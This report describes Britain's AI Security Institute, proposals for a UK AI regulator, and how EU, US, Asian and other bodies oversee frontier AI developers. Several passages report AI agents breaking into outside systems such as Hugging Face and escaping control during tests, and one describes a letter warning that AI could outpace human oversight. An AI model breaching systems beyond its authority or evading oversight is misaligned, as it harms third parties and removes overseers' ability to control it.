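# The UK's planned AI safety agency and how national oversight bodies check AI companies against their commitments

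## What Britain has and what has been proposed

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government body that tests advanced AI models. It has more than 100 technical specialists. It works by agreement with the companies whose models it tests and has no legal power over them. In 2024 ministers first promised a bill to change this, but they later dropped it. In November 2026 a committee of MPs called for a separate regulator with power to stop unsafe models. By the start of December 2026 the government had not announced an "AI safety agency", under that name or a similar one, or introduced a bill to create one. The term "Britain's AI safety agency" therefore refers either to AISI or to the regulator the MPs recommended.

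AISI's work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Developers are the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold, and pre-deployment testing is evaluation before public release. Developers also test their own models, and several have published a safety framework, a policy stating which risks the company tests for and what it will do at each risk level. A threshold is the level at which a developer has said it will act. In Britain, a safety framework is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law obliged the company to make, and no British body is legally responsible for holding the company to it.

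### What AISI does, and where its reach ends

In October 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told the Commons in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that AISI's scientists were evaluating the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to find risks early and test safeguards. He wrote that the government needs such a body because it cannot rely solely on the companies to assess the risks of their own products.

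By most accounts AISI does this well. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment testing and with recruiting strong technical people into government for less than private-sector pay. Safety non-profits abroad use its evaluation tools, and ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar organisations. The vulnerability count comes from the annual report of AISI's parent department, so it is not independent evidence, but the existence of similar organisations abroad is easy to verify.

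All of this depends on the developers' goodwill. AISI can ask for early access to a model before its release, but the company may agree, refuse, or provide the model for only a few days with some of its functions missing, and AISI cannot compel it to do more. AISI must also ask for the company's internal test results and for any list of occasions on which the model acted outside its authority. If the evaluation finds something alarming, AISI can tell the company and ministers, but it cannot delay the release.

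Developers have told MPs that they would not release an unsafe model. But companies apply different safety thresholds, and each judges for itself whether its model meets them, according to *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the MPs' findings. If a company has asked for AISI's opinion, that is one input to its judgement.

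There is a decent case for keeping AISI's access voluntary. AISI gained access to the developers' newest models without a law, and a company may well show more to a helpful tester than to an inspector who can fine it. But companies can withdraw voluntary access. AISI's early access to the leading American models came under threat in 2026 and had returned by October only after British ministers spent weeks talking to the developers and the US government.

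### From a testing agreement to a dropped bill

The government launched AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, around the time of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government team that had been working since April, and was the world's first government-backed AI safety body, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). At the summit, several developers agreed that governments could help test their models before and after release. The agreement was not legally binding, in keeping with government policy at the time. The Conservative government of 2023 proposed to manage AI without a dedicated regulator or statute, for the sake of flexibility, agility and innovation, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

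Labour came to power in July 2024. That November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, promised a bill that would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make AISI an arm's-length body, meaning a public body that works at some distance from ministers. A government could make either change without the other. The first would require companies to submit to testing, while the second would mostly constrain ministers, who would lose the ability to steer AISI's work from day to day. In later arguments about AISI's "statutory footing", it has often been unclear which change the speaker meant.

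In January 2025 the government responded to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a set of recommendations on AI and economic growth. It offered researchers and small firms time on supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge, committed to writing a long-term strategy for computing power, and pointed to more than £25 billion of private investment in data centres. Ministers did not withdraw the promised bill.

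Shortly afterwards Kyle changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". The OECD dates this to January 2025, but the press tied the announcement to the Munich Security Conference, which met in February. Kyle said that the work "won't change", since crime and security already fell within AISI's remit, but his department said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, as Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported. AISI also gained a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI, and a list of defence and security partners that eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* interpreted as a turn away from wider social harms.

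A minister was able to set the new priorities by announcement because no Act defines AISI's purpose.

By December 2025 the government had abandoned the bill. In March 2026 the minister for AI defended not having one, saying that AISI needed no additional statutory powers and that the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong. Hersey (2026), in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*, attributed the government's position to a shift in priorities from safety to growth and "sovereignty", roughly a country's control over the AI it depends on.

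There is some reason to doubt the claim about speed. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens the security rules for essential services such as hospitals, power and water, entered Parliament in November 2025 and had still not become law a year later. Parliament can pass an emergency Act in days when it has to, but a regulator would also need trained inspectors, agreed test methods and a working relationship with a Californian company before its powers were of much use, and those take longer to develop. The strongest argument for the minister's position is that AISI already has the experts, so there would at least be a competent body to help carry out a hurried law.

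On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported that the government under Keir Starmer had privately worked on making testing compulsory, and that the work had lapsed.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the department to which AISI belonged. AI policy and the government's dealings with AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, while online safety went to the culture ministry, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The reorganisation also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government to look for ways to increase growth and improve public services. Its chair is Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced his appointment on 24 July. At the end of November, AISI's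 website still described the institute as part of the abolished department. An Act of its own would have preserved AISI's legal identity and duties through the move, but without one they depend on what the receiving ministers want.

### The autumn of 2026

Over the summer of 2026, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into outside computer systems during tests. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models breached several other organisations. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and an AI regulator. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill was also before Parliament, one of a series introduced by backbenchers, whose bills seldom become law without government support. In early October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that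 the government wanted to lead the world on AI rules but could not agree on how far they should go.

Narayan set out the government's position on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London, drawing on the history of the factory laws. Parliament had passed Acts to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created an inspectorate of four men in 1833. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws, and he presented AISI as such an institution. The comparison is a good one, but it does not obviously help him. AISI has far more than four experts, but it needs an invitation from the companies, whereas the factory inspectors had the legal power to enter mills.

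The minister said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", but the measures announced with the speech were more tentative. The Cabinet Office undertook in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to explore changes to the cyber bill and related rules, to look at how organisations could report near misses (events in which an AI system almost caused harm or almost acted outside its authority), and to prepare for serious incidents involving AI agents. It also promised support for AI verification, the young field of checking whether claims about how a system was built and tested are true.

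Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, noted that protections would be "considered", the bill's strengthening "explored" and near-miss reporting "looked at". She found no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers, and pointed out that even a reporting duty might fall on the hospitals and utilities that suffer an attack rather than on AI companies, as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported. This is because the cyber bill governs the operators of essential services and their suppliers, and would need amending to cover model developers.

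According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October, that would help it establish how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Consultation and secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) would follow. But Smith (2026), in the UnHerd article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described what is probably the same amendment as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

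The two accounts may be closer than they look, because a narrow purpose can require a wide power. An official investigating why an AI agent attacked a hospital, for example, would need to examine the agent, which belongs to a developer, quite possibly an American one. If Smith's reading is right and Parliament agrees to the clause, Britain would gain a statutory power to make developers submit to inspection, without creating a new body. How much of that power officials could use in practice would depend on the secondary legislation. The amendment is still only a proposal, and the bill it is attached to is unfinished.

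MPs asked for much more. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the three limits on AISI described above: no statutory access to models, no compulsory reporting of incidents and no power to halt dangerous work. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require checks of developers' safety claims and halt dangerous work. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the ministers' decisions.

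The committee has eleven members from three parties and considerable standing, but it cannot make the government act on its report. By convention, ministers reply to committee reports within two months, so a reply is due by mid-January 2027.

#### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On 29 November, AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which Downing Street published the next day. The letter is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without human involvement. Developers already use AI to build their next models, and the directors wrote that the full process "has come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They also wrote that present safety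 techniques have significant limitations, and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They added that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relied on a Politico report.

The directors' main conclusion is that, if things go on as they are, AI may develop faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain" about this. Lynch and Corbett report in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* that Burnham read this conclusion to MPs, including the statement of uncertainty.

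AISI has measured the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete on its own. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that this length was at one stage doubling every eight months, that by February 2026 it was doubling every five months or less, and that the strongest models since then have improved faster still. This is good evidence of fast progress on cyber tasks, but much weaker evidence about whether AI could come to run AI research unaided, or whether oversight would fail if it did. The directors' conclusion relies on judgement for both of those points, so their stated uncertainty seems about right.

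The letter is also a fair example of how AISI works. Its directors thought that control over a technology might be slipping, but they could not issue orders or suspend licences, so they wrote to the prime minister.

#### Burnham's guardrails

Burnham answered on 30 November, before the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) he called for urgent international agreement on four guardrails:

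1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors.

The guardrail on independent experts is the most relevant to checking companies. It calls for independent verification, in which someone the developer does not control checks its safety claims. One form is the embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside the company with continuing access to its systems and staff. Developers have started to ask for something like this. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had that November included testing,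 auditing and independent evaluators among his proposed principles for AI legislation.

None of the four guardrails clearly gives anyone the power to stop a model. The closest wording is "step in", which doesn't specify whether a user, the developer or a government would do so. In this respect, the guardrails fall well short of what the MPs had recommended twelve days earlier.

Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027, to adopt the guardrails as a "Manchester Compact" at its leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait a year for the summit, and in the meantime he has asked the developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Such a compact would be a political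 agreement between governments, so even if all of them signed it, developers in Britain would have no new legal duty until Parliament created one.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government nevertheless plans to seek agreement abroad before it introduces dedicated AI legislation at home. The argument for this order is that the leading developers are mostly American and that models cross borders. Narayan made much the same point in his October speech, saying that openly distributed models make it impossible to be an isolated island. However, Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, argued to ITPro that developers are unlikely to open up voluntarily and that Britain could make transparency a condition of operating in the country. That would also take an Act, but it would not need the agreement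 of the rest of the G20.

Funding has progressed faster than legislation. The autumn Budget set aside £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. Most of these purposes are the responsibility of bodies other than AISI, so the sums should not be read as AISI's budget.

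### Three things that are easy to confuse

At the same hearing, Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. The committee, the regulator MPs called for, and older promises about AISI's legal status are easy to confuse, partly because press reports of a "new AI committee" came out within two weeks of the MPs' call.

Making AISI statutory would mean that an Act of Parliament names the institute and sets its functions, so a minister could no longer change its remit with a speech. Statutory status alone would not give AISI power over developers, because many statutory bodies only advise. The Climate Change Committee, for example, has been statutory since 2008 and cannot order anyone to cut emissions. AISI could demand models from developers only if the Act gave it that power. Kyle promised in 2024 both to change the institute's status and to make testing binding. The government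 dropped the bill and had not revived it by early December 2026.

A regulator is a public body that can make or enforce binding requirements. The regulator MPs have in mind would be separate from AISI and have the power to halt training, testing or release. Two parliamentary committees have recommended some kind of AI regulator, but the government has not agreed to create one.

The Cabinet Committee is a group of ministers who settle policy between departments. It is the only one of the three that the government has decided to set up. It differs from the AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance and from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose backbench MPs have the job of criticising ministers. The Cabinet Committee could decide to bring forward a bill to give AISI powers, or to found a regulator, but it cannot itself require a developer to hand over a model.

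## How other countries' oversight bodies are built

Most governments that wanted frontier models examined have set up a body like AISI, with no power to compel developers. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, can demand documents from developers, require access to their models, and start a process that may end in a fine or a model's removal from the European market. South Korea and China also have authorities with legal power over AI companies, but their safety institutes are separate organisations without that power. The federal centre in the United States also lacks such power, and several states have begun to legislate on their own.

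The table compares the main bodies, with AISI for reference. Budget figures for the smaller institutes are the amounts their governments initially announced.

| Body | Legal basis and parent | Staff and budget | Access to models | Can it compel? | Record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | No Act; Cabinet Office | Over 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year | By agreement | No | Regular tests before release |
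| EU: AI Office | AI Act and a Commission decision; Commission's technology department | Over 140 staff before August 2026, with 38 more announced; money comes through the parent department | On demand, up to the level an employee has | Yes | Information requests to about 30 companies; no fines |
| US: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Executive decision; Commerce Department | About $10 million a year | By agreement | No | Tests of American and Chinese models |
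| California: offices that apply SB 53 | State law; emergency services office and attorney general | No dedicated body | None | Publication and incident reports | Law in force since January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act office | State law; Department of Financial Services | New office | None | Publication and incident reports | Law takes effect in January 2027 |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Government decision; a state technology agency | Small secretariat | By agreement | No | Guides to evaluation and adversarial testing |
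| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | AI Basic Act; a state research institute | Small research team | By agreement | No, but the science ministry can | Research and evaluation methods |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Government designation; a university centre | S$50 million for the centre | By agreement | No | Joint tests with other institutes |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Government decision; industry ministry | C$50 million over five years | By agreement | No | Research funding |
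| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Government decision; industry department | A$29.9 million | By agreement | No | Began work in 2026 |
| China: Cyberspace Administration | Cybersecurity law and administrative rules; central government and Party | No comparable figure | Companies must submit to assessment before public release | Yes | Hundreds of registered AI services |

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and not an independent agency. The European Commission (2024) set it up by its own decision in January of that year, inside its department for communications networks and technology (DG CONNECT) and under that department's annual management plan. Article 88 of the *EU AI Act*, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives the Commission the exclusive right to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to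 entrust the work to the AI Office. A national authority that needs these enforcement powers for its own case has to ask the Commission to use them.

Having a single enforcer is an advantage, as Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Under the EU's data protection law, 27 national authorities share the job, some of them short of staff, and the split has slowed enforcement. The drawback of the Commission's arrangement is that enforcement is close to politics. The officials who would propose a fine on an American developer work for the same institution that negotiates trade with the United States. The EU has nothing like the separation between ministers and regulator that British MPs recommended.

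The office is also fairly small for what it has to do. In the spring of 2026, the European Commission's *European AI Office* page listed more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, in six units, one of which deals with AI safety. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. At the end of July the Commission announced another 38 people to monitor companies, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported. Even if all 38 went to the safety unit, it would have about 80 people, fewer than AISI has on its technical staff.

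Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends that the office have at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. He also notes that the office will have more work under recent amendments to the AI Act, because it will supervise AI products whose maker also built the underlying model.

### How a signature becomes a standard

The AI Act states the duties of frontier developers in broad terms. A company whose model carries "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models, must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Officials can't easily tell from this wording whether a particular company has evaluated its model well enough.

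The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted it, with companies and other interested groups taking part, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. A company that signs it commits to writing a safety framework, sending it to the AI Office, and reporting on each model before releasing it in Europe.

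Signing is voluntary, but it has legal consequences, which arise in this order:

1. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to comply with the Act.
2. A senior executive signs for the company, and the Commission puts the company's name on a public list.
3. The company may then point to the Code as proof that it is meeting its duties under the Act, instead of making its own case from scratch.
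4. In return, the Commission concentrates its enforcement on whether the company is keeping to the Code.

The legal basis for the last step is artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*, which allows the AI Office to monitor developers' compliance, "including their adherence to approved codes of practice". An official can therefore take the Code's measures one at a time and ask for evidence of each. A company that signed the Code will find it hard to object that a measure is unreasonable. A safety framework has no comparable status in Britain.

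By September 2026 the list had 21 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta had not signed, and no leading Chinese developer was on the list.

A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to comply with the Act. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission asks such a company to explain how its own measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code's measures. It also warns the company to expect more requests for information and for access to its models, on the grounds that the Commission knows less about companies that haven't signed. This gives companies an incentive to sign, provided that the office has enough staff to make not signing burdensome.

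The Code has some weaknesses. A signatory may withdraw at any time. The Act would still bind it, but the AI Office would no longer have an agreed checklist for that company and would have to argue about what the Act's broad duties require. The AI Office must also review the Code at least every two years, and existing signatories are free not to sign a new version, so drafters who make it much stricter risk losing the companies they most want to cover. The Commission also promised to treat early signatories who had not yet put every measure in place as acting in good faith. That was sensible in August 2025, when the text was a few weeks old, but the promise has no stated end date.

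A signatory can also comply with the Code on paper without being safe. Christoph warns that the whole system could generate documents that meet a legal requirement but contain nothing useful about the model. The Code alone can't prevent this. It depends on whether officials investigate beyond the documents, which they have had the power to do since August 2026.

### The powers since 2 August 2026

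The duties on developers took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them a year later. The Commission presents the change as gradual. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues", meetings where the AI Office and a developer go through the developer's risk assessments, as the Commission's preferred first tool. The formal powers are for cases where these dialogues are not enough.

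The lightest of them is the request for information. Under the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), the Commission may ask a developer for the documents the Act requires it to draw up, and for anything else the Commission needs to judge whether the developer is complying. A scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt a request.

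The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a developer's model on two grounds. The first is to check compliance, but only if the information from the developer has proved insufficient, so a developer can avoid testing on this ground by giving full and convincing answers. The second is to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, and the office can do this even if the developer's information was sufficient. In both cases, the office must first consult the AI Board.

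The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) clarified on 20 July how far testers can go. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. This may cover the source code, the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the machines that run the model, and testers may inspect and alter the state of the system during testing. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, the developer would learn what the testers were looking for and could prepare its next model accordingly.

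The Commission may send outside experts in its place. To judge their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management and staff, and contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection proves right. These are good rules, but they may leave few candidates. Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models as very thin, and many of them earn their living testing models for developers.

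Under Article 93 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission can then require a developer to comply, to reduce a risk that an evaluation has exposed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can avoid this by offering commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this procedure with the way the EU settles competition cases. The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie case that the developer broke the Act.

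That comes close to what British MPs want from their regulator, but the Commission's emergency power concerns the supply of a model in Europe. It is much less clear that the power covers a model in training, or one that a developer is using internally in California. This difference matters because the summer's break-ins happened during internal tests.

Accounts also differ on whether the AI Office can interview a developer's staff. AP reported that the Commission reserves the right to do so during investigations. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists interviews and inspections of premises under a separate article on AI products that the office supervises directly, not among the powers over models. If Mondaq is right, officials can examine a model but may have no formal right to interview the people who trained it.

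### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right, because he is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of the 29th, which may explain Mondaq's date.

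On 1 September the Commission confirmed that more than 30 companies had received questions, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. Virkkunen later said in an interview with TVN24 (*Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*) that about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had to answer questions about safety, and about 20 had to answer questions about copyright and training data. The list also included Chinese companies. The safety questions covered the outside experts who test the companies' models and how the companies monitor models once they are on the market. The office also sent guidance on how external evaluations should be done, which will probably affect the companies' practice more than the questions will.

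Press reports have generally described the requests as binding, but Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the AI Act's rules on AI products, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. Mondaq describes no option to decline for models and writes that a developer who ignores a request risks a fine. Every company replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, so whether a developer can decline is still untested.

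Those break-ins were the office's first hard case. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had since changed. Explaining the questions to four Portuguese journalists, Virkkunen said the companies had filed the incident reports that the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, fines can't make reporting complete, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

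Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported at the start of December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. The report relies on unnamed sources, and a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. According to Bloomberg's sources, the main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research and the agents escaped during research, so the Commission might have to argue that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal work.

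There is no public sign that the office has yet used its power to evaluate a model. In September the Commission was still building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). That month the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The agency had access because Anthropic granted it after negotiations with Brussels, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

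IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that Narayan told Reuters Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the big Western companies. He has an interest in saying so, but AISI did get early access to Mythos, which fits his claim. So far AISI has seen more models early, while the European body has been able to make companies explain themselves afterwards.

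Four months is too short a time to judge the AI Office fairly. Christoph compares its enforcement with that of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's rules taking effect, but fined nobody in the first year. Opening proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January would match that pace.

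### The American federal centre

The US government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as Britain's, under an executive order from President Biden. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let the institute test their models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and not backed by an Act of Congress.

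In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its purpose. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, CAISI would help companies write voluntary security standards, make further voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, especially in cyber, biological and chemical fields. It would also examine foreign models for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

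The centre's latest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order for the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", Yadav reports in *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*. The order applies to the executive branch wherever the law permits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. It is very probably the reason for the centre's new name, which reporters were using by 12 October, though the exact date of the change is uncertain. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that the order for now defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence, so the centre's field of work is unchanged.

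Control of the centre has also moved. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to bring three of the centre's senior officials into the White House, to work under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited the adviser and the director to help run the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move may give the testers more influence on White House decisions about AI, but it also brings them closer to people with a strong interest in the test results.

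The centre does all this on about $10 million a year, around an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an AP story carried by WSOC-TV. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint puts AISI's budget at about £66 million a year, which is consistent with that ratio. The centre can also draw on other parts of government, including NIST's laboratories and the defence and energy departments, so the gap in capacity is smaller than the gap in funding. Its budget is still very small for the country where most frontier developers are based.

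The quality of the centre's work is hard to judge from outside. In 2024 NIST also set up a consortium of companies and universities to advise on measuring AI safety. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that by the time NIST renamed the consortium in 2026, it had about 280 members and the agency had published no records of its meetings, goals or results.

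The administration relies on developers' promises about their conduct. On the day of the renaming order, OpenAI's president and the heads of several other companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), they promised to keep internal monitoring teams, commission independent outside assessments, and have a board committee read the audit reports and make sure faults are fixed. The accord is voluntary and gives CAISSI no power to check whether companies comply. A White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to recommend federal action, including on how companies report breaches and hacks.

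### The American states

California acted first, with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can take a developer to court. The law created no body to test models, and the office that receives the reports mostly deals with earthquakes, floods and wildfires. California can therefore learn what a developer has promised and when something has gone badly wrong, but it has few people who could tell whether the developer's account is accurate.

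Two other Californian measures try to solve this with private checkers. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, proposed that the state approve private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers against them. Certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, from Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register in which AI auditors would have to enrol, and a channel for complaints about their conduct. The two fit together fairly well, because a certificate is worth little if anyone can call themselves an auditor. But a register would identify auditors without showing that they can test a frontier model, and there are hardly any agreed methods for doing so.

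New York gave the job to its financial regulator. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law and added an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services. The office will assess large developers and report publicly each year, and the law takes effect in January 2027. The department has long experience of examining banks and insurers and knows how to assess a company's internal controls, but it will have to learn about AI from the beginning. A technical institute like AISI would instead need to learn how to supervise companies.

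Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either on verification by requiring annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. Annual audits suit slow-changing controls, such as who may approve a release or whether staff keep proper records, better than they suit the models themselves. Developers now release several models a year, so a model may already be obsolete when the auditor arrives. Much will also depend on who chooses the auditor. In ordinary company audits, the company picks and pays its own auditor, while the European Commission appoints its own experts for an evaluation and can dismiss them.

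In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws like these in court, on the grounds that companies should face a single national policy. A regulator that relies on state law could therefore lose its legal basis through a court ruling or an Act of Congress. A British regulator would not face this problem, because Parliament can legislate for the whole country.

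### Asia, Canada and Australia

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The institute writes guides to evaluating AI and to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 set up a cabinet-level headquarters under the prime minister and calls for companies to cooperate with the government, but it contains no penalties. Ministers can look into a harmful case and advise the company.

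South Korea is the closest existing example of what Peter Kyle promised for AISI in 2024. Its institute opened that November inside a state electronics research institute, and the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives it a statutory basis. The Act gives compulsory powers to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which can demand documents, inspect a company and order it to correct a breach. The institute has no such powers and instead does research and develops tests. The ministry promised at least a year's grace before it imposes fines, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer.

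Singapore, Canada and Australia have research institutes without powers. In 2024, Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute. The centre has led joint tests with other countries' institutes, including tests of how well safeguards work in languages other than English. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 and runs much of the research through existing scientific bodies. A Canadian AI bill with penalties was before Parliament at the time, but it died when the session ended in January 2025. In November 2025, Australia announced an institute within its industry department to advise existing sector regulators.

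Several of these bodies, along with AISI, CAISSI and the EU, belong to an international network on AI measurement and evaluation, where they compare test methods. Comparing methods may be the most useful thing a small institute does, because a handful of testers cannot examine every new model but can learn from a partner how to run a test and how far to trust the result.

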